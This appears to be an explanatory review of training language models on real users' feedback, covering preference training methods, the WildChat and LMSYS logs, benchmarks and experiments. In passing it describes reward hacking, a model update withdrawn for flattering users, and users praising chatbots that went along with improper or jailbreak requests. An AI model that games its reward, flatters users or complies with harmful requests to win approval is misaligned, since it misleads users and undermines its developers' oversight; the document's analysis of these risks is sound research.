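# Training language models on real-world user feedback, and whether satisfied users mean alignment with human values

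## Tuning a model on feedback, and the claim made for it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. A model with only this training may invent facts, or ignore an instruction and carry on in the style of a web page. To make it a better assistant, developers train it further, first on examples of good responses and then on judgments about which of its responses people prefer. This last stage, called preference training, strongly influences how a chatbot behaves towards its users.

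Most of those judgments have come from annotators, who are paid to assess responses by written guidelines, or from other language models used in their place. A newer line of work uses in-the-wild feedback, which is what real users express about a model's responses during ordinary use, such as through a thumbs-up, a complaint or a word of thanks. Researchers who train on it often describe the result as better "aligned", a word that can mean anything from doing what the user asked to acting on what people in general hold to be right. Whether training on user feedback can align a model in that stronger sense is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one. Both parts depend on how the training uses the judgments.

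### From comparisons to a trained model

The template for tuning a model on feedback is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, the answer the contractor preferred and the one they liked less.

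From these pairs the developers fitted a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

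Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the formula gives a chance of 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, that a person picks A. To fit the network, the developer starts with choices that annotators have already made and adjusts the network until its rewards make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual choice. Here, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B.

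Only the gap between the two rewards affects the prediction. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so the scale has no point at which a response becomes good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The gap measures how predictably people choose A over B, not how much the choice matters to them. The formula also can't show whether individuals are inconsistent or the population is divided, because a one-point gap fits both a population in which everyone picks A 73% of the time and one in which 73% always pick A and the rest always pick B. Disagreement of some kind is common in this work. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, a figure that matches the example only by coincidence.

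Next comes reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where β sets how heavily drifting away from the starting model counts against the score. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is only accurate on text like the text that annotators compared, and a model free to go anywhere will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Raising the score without improving what the score was meant to stand for goes by the name of reward hacking.

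Reinforcement learning on language models is slow and often unstable, and Rafailov's team found a way to avoid it. The objective above has an exact solution: multiply the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward / β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this solution gives the reward implied by any tuned model. A response's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore train on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected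 one, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO simplifies training, but it optimizes the same objective and keeps the assumption that one hidden score explains everyone's choices.

Both methods need pairs of answers, but a person chatting with an assistant usually sees only one. *WildFeedback* (2024) completes the pair by generating a better answer to set beside the one a user complained about. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does without pairs. Its method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, uses single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. It draws on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against a reference point and feel losses more keenly than equal gains. KTO computes a reward as DPO does, compares it with a reference point that represents the model's output in general,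 and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve, so that further differences have little effect once an answer is far above or below the reference point. The developer can weight desirable and undesirable responses separately.

On models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, and it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. This matters for user feedback because the numbers of good and bad marks are rarely equal. However, the main comparison used single examples made by splitting existing preference pairs. It shows that KTO can learn from marks in this format, but it didn't test whether marks that users click in a chat window are as informative as those in a research dataset.

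### Whose judgment

The mathematics is the same whoever does the judging, so any claim made for the tuned model has to rest on the source of the judgments. Annotators work to instructions. OpenAI's contractors passed a screening test, followed written guidelines and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. They put helpfulness to the user first during training, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what those customers had wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guesses could be wrong.

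An LLM judge, a language model used to score or compare other models' responses, costs far less. For the best-known dataset of this kind, *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions, drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A reward model trained only on these scores picked the human-preferred response 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, where guessing would give 50%. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still uses a language model as the judge, and takes UltraFeedback's original pairs as a baseline for newer ways of choosing which responses to compare. Researchers usually justify the practice by citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong judges agree with human preferences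 more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another.

Only users know what they wanted. Their feedback is explicit when they leave a rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, and implicit when a researcher has to infer satisfaction or dissatisfaction from what they write or do next. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give the example of a user who receives a chart and asks "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which suggests that the first attempt fell short. Following earlier work, they sort such messages into praise and four kinds of negative reaction: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing. Implicit feedback is behavioural when it comes from what users do rather than what they write, such as copying the answer, abandoning the chat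 or coming back the next day. A company can collect behavioural signals on every user without asking them anything, but these signals are the furthest from a stated opinion of the response.

### Two public logs

Companies seldom release their users' conversations, so open research on in-the-wild feedback relies heavily on two public collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one of them, *WildChat*, by putting two free chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users needed no account, but they had to agree, on two successive screens, to the collection and release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the team gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, with the most coming from the United States, Russia and China. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for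 help with writing. At least one of two toxicity detectors flagged about 10% of users' messages, and most of the flagged material was sexual. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its last year needs care. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic that did not look like conversation, and used only the material from before September 2024.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran a free website where visitors could talk to 25 models, and in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* they released a million of the conversations held there between April and August 2023. Visitors consented through the site's terms of use. They could chat with a single model, put a question to two models of their choice, or enter Chatbot Arena, where two anonymous models answer side by side and the visitor votes for the better answer. The votes count toward a public ranking. Nearly half of the conversations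 are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from the same research group, because it was the site's default.

LMSYS and WildChat users came for different reasons. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, and Liu and colleagues likewise find WildChat closer to everyday needs. The difference is one of degree, since LMSYS-Chat-1M also includes ordinary chats with a single model, and some WildChat users try to trick the chatbot into producing forbidden output.

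Neither log comes with ratings. The LMSYS release leaves out the Arena votes, and WildChat consists of transcripts with rough locations and browser details. Researchers must infer feedback from users' follow-up messages, which only about 41% of WildChat conversations contain.

### The benchmarks

Researchers check whether tuning has helped by comparing models on standard benchmarks, which are fixed public sets of prompts with a fixed scoring rule. Six benchmarks are relevant to the experiments on user feedback.

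- **AlpacaEval 2** has 805 questions. An LLM judge compares each answer with a baseline model's, and the score is the share of wins. Models could once raise that share simply by writing more, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction for length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction lifted the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.
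- **Arena-Hard** consists of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. As *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) explains, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with the Arena's own rankings.
- **MT-Bench** tests short conversations with 80 questions in eight categories, among them writing, mathematics and role-play. An LLM judge grades each answer on a ten-point scale.
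- **WildBench** takes hard tasks from real users, and an LLM judge again does the scoring. *WildBench* (2024) presents them as more varied and demanding than AlpacaEval's; Zhao and colleagues set aside 14,743 WildChat conversations as its raw material.
- **IFEval** tests obedience to instructions that leave no room for opinion. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote about 500 prompts around 25 types of instruction, such as "write in more than 400 words", and a program checks the result.
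- **MMLU-Pro** tests knowledge and reasoning. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) offers ten options per question where its predecessor MMLU had four, and *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) counts more than 12,000 questions in 14 academic fields. An answer key settles the score.

So a language model scores four of the six, and no user takes part in scoring any of them. The high agreement with Chatbot Arena is in how the two methods rank whole models. It does not mean that the judge and a user would agree about a particular answer.

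### From preferences to values

Suppose the training works, and users end up happier with the answers they get. Going from there to alignment with human values takes an argument, which the people who make the move rarely write out. In full it would run like this:

1. A user's reaction to a response reveals what that user prefers.
2. Training on such reactions makes the model satisfy those preferences.
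3. What users prefer is good for them and acceptable to others.
4. The sum of users' preferences is what humans value.

Therefore a model tuned on user feedback is better aligned with human values.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan, gets warm praise and types "thanks, just what I needed". Premise 1 requires the thanks to mean that the user wanted this response and was not merely being polite. Premise 2 requires that training on many such messages gives people more of what they wanted, and not just more of whatever draws thanks. Experiments can test both premises. Premise 3 requires the praise to have also been good for the user, who is about to borrow money because of it, and tolerable for the lender. The best-known reason to doubt this is OpenAI's withdrawal in April 2025 of a GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Premise 4 would still need support even if every user were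 satisfied and unharmed, because it equates a total of individual wants with what people hold to be good or right, which conversation logs alone could not establish.

The premises fail independently, and a good result on one is easily mistaken for support of the conclusion. The first abstract of *WildFeedback*, from August 2024, is an example. It describes preference datasets that "more accurately reflect authentic human values", says two sentences later that the dataset "reflects genuine user preferences", and ends by offering a solution for "aligning LLMs with true human values". It switches between preferences and values without connecting them. The later text of the paper gives its aim as learning "the broader mode of all individuals' preferences" and builds its test set around the majority view, which puts premise 4 into practice.

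Abstracts are loosely worded, and other papers also treat preferences as evidence of values. Cui and colleagues write that preference data, at sufficient scale, "reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators", although GPT-4 annotated the data in their own paper.

Ouyang and colleagues were more careful in their claims about InstructGPT. They note that the literature often uses terms like "human preferences" or "human values", and say that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. They add that customers supplied the prompts, and that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform longer than those people want. They also think it is impossible to train one system that fits everyone's preferences at once.

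## What a user's reaction tells about a response

The argument from user feedback to human values assumes that a user's reaction to a response shows what that user prefers. But a chat log contains only messages, so a researcher must first decide which messages are reactions to the previous response and whether each one is favourable.

### Finding reactions in a log

*WildFeedback* looks for reactions in WildChat with 18 rubrics, nine for what satisfied users do and nine for what dissatisfied users do. They are adapted, with small changes, from SPUR, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024. SPUR repeatedly prompts GPT-4 to derive a list of recurring signs from conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR to score whole conversations from −100 to 100, by subtracting a dissatisfaction score from a satisfaction score. For WildFeedback,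 GPT-4 instead read each user message and picked every label that applied. The table lists the labels and each one's share of all the labels that human annotators assigned in a validation sample.

| Sign of satisfaction | Share | Sign of dissatisfaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: uses positive words or emoji | 30% | Revision: asks for changes or repeats the question | 50% |
| Gratitude: thanks or compliments the assistant | 20% | Factual error: points out a mistake or contradiction | 19% |
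| Getting there: finds the answer better but not yet right | 18% | Negative feedback: expresses annoyance or anger | 10% |
| Acknowledgment: confirms understanding or agreement | 16% | Style: wants another length, format or tone | 7% |
| Compliance: follows the assistant's advice | 5% | Insufficient detail: wants something more specific | 6% |
| Humour: jokes with the assistant | 4% | Unrealistic expectation: won't accept the assistant's limits | 5% |
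| Positive closure: ends on a good note without a further request | 3% | Ignored: implies that the answer missed the point | 4% |
| Learning: shows curiosity about something new | 3% | No engagement: leaves the assistant's questions unanswered | under 1% |
| Personal details: shares more about themselves | 2% | Lower quality: finds the service worse than before | 0% |

Some of these signs are weak evidence of what a user prefers. People may share personal details because they need help or because they are pleased, and "getting there" counts as satisfaction even though the user isn't satisfied yet. Half of the dissatisfaction labels are requests for revision, which can follow a decent first draft as easily as a bad one.

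GPT-4 found satisfaction in 5,447 of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations (3.7%) and dissatisfaction in 13,582 (9.1%). The paper adds these percentages and reports that 12.8% of conversations contain feedback, but this counts conversations with both kinds twice. GPT-4 found satisfaction in 1.3% of the 628,467 individual utterances and dissatisfaction in 4.4%.

To check GPT-4's labels, four expert annotators labelled more than 500 utterances from 50 conversations. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two labellers always agree. Between GPT-4 and the annotators, it was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. Agreement among the annotators was only slightly higher, at 0.70 and 0.54, so even experts often disagree about whether a user is dissatisfied. Of the messages GPT-4 labelled dissatisfied, about 83% were correct, but it found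 only 48% of the messages the annotators considered dissatisfied. These rates imply that GPT-4 applied the label to about 17% of the test messages, compared with 4.4% of the whole log. The test conversations must therefore have contained far more complaints than usual, and the 83% may not hold for WildChat in general.

### How often users react

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort feedback into the five types that Liu and colleagues later adopted. This list is shorter and stays closer to the wording of the user's message. One of the three researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, dropped those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223.

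| Type of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "You're wrong." | 13 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you" | 9 |

An open model called Mixtral was then used to find the same cases. It returned 134, of which 58 were correct, so more than half were false alarms, and it missed about two in five of the real cases. Many of the false alarms were debatable. One user told a chatbot that they were interested in how it worked, got a general description, and asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for missing information, which counts as a mild complaint, while the human reader labeled it a new question. The rubric in *BoRP*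 (2026), which scores how far users accept an answer, gives four points out of five when a user asks a logically related follow-up question. The same message can therefore count as negative, neutral or positive feedback, depending on the scheme.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the share rose from 43 of 74 second messages to 24 of 25 from the fifth onwards, but Don-Yehiya's team had already found feedback in those conversations. Most of the feedback was negative at every stage.

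By this count, more than 90% of follow-up messages in WildChat contain feedback, while WildFeedback's labels cover at most 6% of utterances in the same log. GPT-4 misses half the dissatisfaction, which could explain a twofold difference but not one this large. Liu's team read only 34 WildChat conversations, many of them long, and probably counted many ordinary requests for more as feedback. Any estimate of how common user feedback is depends heavily on which conversations are sampled and what counts as feedback.

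Detecting feedback automatically is also much harder in full conversations. GPT-4o-mini told feedback from other messages with 81% accuracy when given three-message excerpts and an improved prompt. On the fully labelled conversations, its accuracy fell to 42%, and it found only 36% of the feedback. About two-thirds of the messages in that test contained feedback, so labelling every message as feedback would have been 67% accurate.

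### What a complaint can mean

Even when the detector correctly identifies a complaint, the complaint is uncertain evidence that the response was bad. In the simplest case, the response contains an error. For example, a user asks for a command to delete inactive accounts, gets one that deletes every account, and objects. Anyone else with the same request would have the same reason to object, so the model should be trained away from that response.

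Other complaints follow a vague request. Liu's team give the example "By house, I mean apartments, not condo", from a user who apparently hadn't specified this at first. The first answer may have been based on a sensible reading of the request. If so, the model should learn to ask what the user means rather than to avoid that answer.

Users can also change what they want during a conversation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. The recipe was a good answer to the original question, and training a model to avoid it would make the answers worse for most other people who ask for pasta. To see how common such cases are, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each complaint in a set of real conversations would apply to all future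 users with the same question. It judged that only 47.9% would. A human checked a sample of 165 of these judgments and agreed with 86%.

Finally, the user may want something that the model should not provide, and complain because it refused. Such cases seem uncommon. Liu and colleagues found refusals in about 2.5% of LMSYS responses and under 1% of WildChat responses, with no clear difference between responses that drew complaints and the rest. These cases matter even if they are rare, because training on the complaints would push the model to comply when it should refuse. WildFeedback used a model to write better answers to replace the ones users disliked, with the added instruction "The response should be safe", but concedes that this is not foolproof.

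A thumbs-down doesn't show which of these four situations occurred, and the "revision" label covers at least three of them. A written complaint helps both to identify the situation and to repair the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much feedback helps with repair by planting errors in good answers to difficult prompts and asking models to improve them. The small model Qwen3-8B repaired 49% of the answers without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% without feedback and 96% with full feedback. A language model wrote the complaints in this experiment, so they were clearer than most complaints from real users.

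On 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for the larger one. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined which issues were resolved. Its verdicts matched those of human checkers well on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24), so the result on real complaints is much less secure. The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback was judged to resolve the complaint, and had the same judge compare the two answers without seeing the complaint. It rated the answer written with feedback higher in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The researchers suggest that users supply information the judge lacks, but because the judge agreed so weakly with human checkers, some of those answers may not have resolved the complaint.

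A complaint with a stated reason is thus good evidence of what one user wanted at that point in the conversation. But for about half of the real complaints, other users would not want the same thing.

### What praise can mean

Praise is rarer than complaint and no easier to interpret. From each log, Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to a complaint and 1,000 at random, and scored them all with an automatic toxicity detector. In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read through them and found that users tended to praise the model when it went along with an improper request instead of refusing.

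Prompt quality followed a different pattern in each log. The researchers scored prompts on seven criteria, including specificity and complexity. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise averaged 0.18, against 0.31 for random ones. Many came from users trying to trick the model into breaking its own rules ("jailbreaking"). These users praised the model to encourage it to go further, so their praise was not only a judgment of the response. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise scored highest, at 0.33 against 0.31, perhaps because people with concrete and demanding tasks appreciate a good answer.

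The toxicity gap is small, and the researchers sorted the prompts with the same kind of automatic detection that missed most of the feedback in full conversations. Random sorting errors would make a real difference between the groups look smaller, but errors that depend on the subject of the conversation could create a difference where none exists. Still, the examples of users praising forbidden answers are real. They are consistent with premise 1, since those users wanted what they got, but they count against premise 3, which requires that what users want is acceptable to others.

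Praise can also be sincere but mistaken. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, note that a software developer may like a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or be annoyed by a correct one that they don't understand. A reaction reflects how good the response seemed at the time, so a developer who wants working code but praises broken code gives feedback that contradicts their own preference.

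### Who reacts

Most responses get no reaction. Nam and colleagues studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using an internal coding assistant at Google in the spring of 2025. The developers gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and 2% of conversations included such a rating. A language model labeled the tone of their messages negative in about 7% of turns and positive in about 1%. The researchers checked its labels by hand and found that 75% were right. Casual users of a public chatbot may behave differently from these professionals, who used the tool regularly.

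Users who say nothing may still be dissatisfied. Don-Yehiya's team reviewed a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which earlier researchers had marked 48 errors, and found only 11 cases of feedback, so most of the errors passed without comment. In the feedback the team extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M, negative comments outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to one. They suggest this is because a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanks brings no practical benefit. By the same logic, users who have given up on getting a better answer have little reason to complain.

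The people who react also differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs given to Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that users choose whether to rate and may do so mostly after very good or very bad conversations. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 81% of respondents who finished the questionnaire used chatbots daily, against 29% of those who finished only part of it. Satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the two groups, but only 20 of the partial respondents had rated it, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The survey is only a rough guide to who gives feedback, since completing a questionnaire differs from clicking a thumb.

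If keen users reacted more often but did so equally to every response, their views would count for too much, but no style of response would gain simply by provoking reactions. A further distortion arises when some responses prompt pleased readers to react more than others do. The rate of favourable reactions is a product:

favourable reactions per reader = share of readers pleased × share of pleased readers who react

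Suppose two responses answer the same question. Response A is plain and accurate. It pleases 90% of readers, and 1% of those pleased react. Response B is warmer but less useful. It pleases only 70%, but its warmth encourages replies, so 2% of those pleased react. Favourable reactions therefore come from 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% of A's readers and 0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4% of B's. A reward model trained to predict favourable reactions will score B higher, although B disappoints three times as many readers. More data only makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking, since a million readings of each would produce about 9,000 favourable reactions to A and 14,000 to B. At these levels of satisfaction, B gets more favourable reactions whenever its pleased readers are more than about 1.29 times as likely to react as A's.

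Whether counting complaints corrects this depends on how readily disappointed readers complain about each answer. If 5% of them complain about either answer, A draws complaints from 0.5% of all readers and B from 1.5%. Favourable reactions then make up 64% of all reactions to A and 48% of those to B, so A ranks higher again. But people may hesitate to complain about a friendly answer like B. If only 1% of B's disappointed readers complain, its complaints fall to 0.3% of all readers and its favourable share rises to 82%, above A's 64%.

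Dividing each favourable rate by the share of pleased readers who react would give the true figures, since 0.9% / 1% = 90% and 1.4% / 2% = 70%. That share can't be calculated from the log, because pleased and disappointed readers look the same there if they write nothing. To estimate it, the developer would have to ask a random sample of readers, including those who hadn't reacted, what they thought of the answer, and get most of them to reply.

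## What happened when models were trained on conversation logs

Premise 2 holds only if training on users' reactions gives people more of what they want. Researchers have mostly tested this offline, by training a model on a finished conversation log and comparing its benchmark scores before and after. The people in the log never use the trained model, so the scores don't measure what they think of it. Experiments on live users are rarer because they require a deployed product.

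A model's score can rise after training on conversation logs for reasons unrelated to user feedback. In many of the experiments, a stronger model writes the answers that a weaker one learns from. This is called distillation, and it usually helps regardless of what the users said. The prompts also come from real people with real tasks, and may be better training data than the prompts in older datasets. To support premise 2, an experiment has to show an improvement beyond what the stronger model's answers and the realistic prompts would have produced without the feedback.

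### Rewriting the answers that users disliked

*WildFeedback* turned the complaints that GPT-4 had found in WildChat into 20,281 preference pairs. For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, such as concise and direct answers. The conversation up to the disappointing answer became the prompt, and that answer became the rejected one. GPT-4o then wrote the preferred answer, with the summary among its instructions. The two answers differ in more than their attention to the complaint, because an older ChatGPT model wrote the rejected one.

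For a second version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both answers, one with the summary of the user's wishes and one without it. Small models are poor at following such summaries, and only about half of their preferred answers matched what the user wanted, compared with more than 70% of GPT-4's. The team therefore used GPT-4 to filter out the answers that didn't match, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each model.

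The team trained three small open models on each version, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback prompts with new answers. Either GPT-4 wrote two answers to each prompt and picked the better one, or the model being trained wrote five and GPT-4 picked the best.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
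|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi 3**, before training | 24.3 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 7.32 |
| WildFeedback, own answers | 29.0 | 27.1 | 30.1 | 7.42 |
| UltraFeedback, own answers | 27.2 | 25.9 | 28.7 | 7.40 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 answers | 34.9 | 36.6 | 32.4 | 7.75 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 answers | 32.5 | 38.4 | 30.5 | 7.68 |
| **LLaMA 3**, before training | 22.9 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 7.10 |
| WildFeedback, own answers | 30.1 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 7.15 |
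| UltraFeedback, own answers | 28.8 | 34.1 | 20.2 | 7.04 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 answers | 34.2 | 42.8 | 32.9 | 7.57 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 answers | 32.2 | 43.2 | 32.6 | 7.49 |
| **Qwen 2**, before training | 28.7 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 7.55 |
| WildFeedback, own answers | 42.6 | 34.4 | 36.1 | 8.02 |
| UltraFeedback, own answers | 38.3 | 34.2 | 29.2 | 7.72 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 answers | 39.4 | 33.5 | 27.9 | 7.60 |
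| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 answers | 40.6 | 32.5 | 27.6 | 7.66 |

Every model trained on WildFeedback scored higher on every benchmark than it had before the training. When Phi 3 was trained with GPT-4's answers, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 15.4% to 32.4%.

The team also writes that models trained on WildFeedback "consistently" outperform those trained on UltraFeedback, and they do in 19 of the table's 24 comparisons. Qwen 2 with GPT-4's answers scored higher with UltraFeedback on length-controlled win rate and MT-Bench. Phi 3 with GPT-4's answers and LLaMA 3 with either kind of answer had higher raw win rates with UltraFeedback. These three exceptions matter less than Qwen 2's because raw win rates favour long answers.

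Most of the improvement would have happened without any user feedback. Averaged over the three models, the length-controlled win rate started at 25.3%. Training on GPT-4's answers to UltraFeedback prompts raised it to 35.1%, and training on GPT-4's answers in WildFeedback raised it to 36.2%. With 805 questions, a win rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a one-point gap is weak evidence. The gap was wider when the models wrote their own answers, with 31.4% for UltraFeedback and 33.9% for WildFeedback. But the two datasets have different prompts, and the team trained no model on WildChat prompts without the users' complaints, so the prompts could explain the gap.

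### What a complaint adds to a better answer

Liu and colleagues ran that comparison. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts from the logs, then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. In one condition, the prompts were a random sample of 20,000. In a second, all the prompts had originally led to a complaint, but GPT-4o-mini saw only the prompt. In a third, it also saw the old answer and the complaint. The team separately tried KTO on the logged answers, marking each as good if the user had praised it and bad if the user had complained. The table shows the results for WildChat. All scores from the GPT-4o-mini conditions are averages over five training runs.

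| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

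Mistral's improvement came mostly from distillation. Training on GPT-4o-mini's new answers to random prompts raised its WildBench score from −19.0 to 56.2. Using only prompts that had drawn complaints reduced the score to 51.7, and also showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints reduced it to 31.8. On MT-Bench, however, showing the complaints helped both models, with Vicuna scoring 6.86, compared with 6.19 when trained on random prompts. The pattern was similar but weaker with the LMSYS log, where showing the complaints lowered the models' WildBench scores by 4 and 8 points, raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score by 0.15, and left Mistral's unchanged.

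Choosing prompts that had drawn complaints might have focused training on the model's weak spots, even without the text of the complaints. With prompts chosen this way from either log, Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose and Mistral's fell. The paper's text reports improvements in three of the four cases, but its table shows only two.

Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for the split between the benchmarks. MT-Bench questions average about 92 tokens (words or word fragments), while WildBench questions average about 499 and usually spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such detailed instructions less closely. The training format makes this likely, because the model sees only the original request but learns to give an answer that reflects a later message. It would learn from the late request for vegan pasta to give vegan recipes to everyone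 who asks for pasta.

An off-the-shelf reward model gave similar results when it compared GPT-4o-mini's answers directly. Given only the original request, it scored the answer written with the complaint higher than the one written without it in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When it was also given the complaint, the figures were 48% and 44%. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini's answers resolved the complaint about as well when written without it as when written with it.

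KTO did not use a stronger model to write new answers, and its results were mixed. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with either log. Mistral improved a good deal on WildChat data, but WildChat's answers came from GPT models, so Mistral may have been learning from a stronger model here too.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own revised answers, so distillation from a stronger model can't explain the gains. The researchers, most of them at Meta, kept the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B write new answers in place of ChatGPT's. Llama then revised the answers that the users' next messages seemed to criticise, and DPO trained it to prefer the revisions. One weakness of the design is that the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, not Llama's. In the control condition, Llama answered again without seeing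 the user's reaction or its own first attempt.

On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 20.9% to 34.7% in the control condition and to 35.2% with users' guidance. On Arena-Hard, it rose from 21.3% to 50.0% in the control condition and to 51.2% with guidance. The guidance made a larger difference on a test built from 100 held-out WildChat users, where a language model judged which answer each user would have liked better. On that test, Llama's win rate against the original ChatGPT answers rose from 32.5% to 46.3% in the control condition and to 52.0% with guidance. In a human study, ten recruits preferred the guided model to Llama without this training 72.6% of the time. The guided model was given a description of each user, and the recruits didn't compare it with the control.

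Much of the improvement in both conditions came from a filter. Before training Llama, the researchers scored each pair with an existing reward model, Athene, and discarded revisions that scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without the filter, revisions guided by users' messages gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the standard benchmarks.

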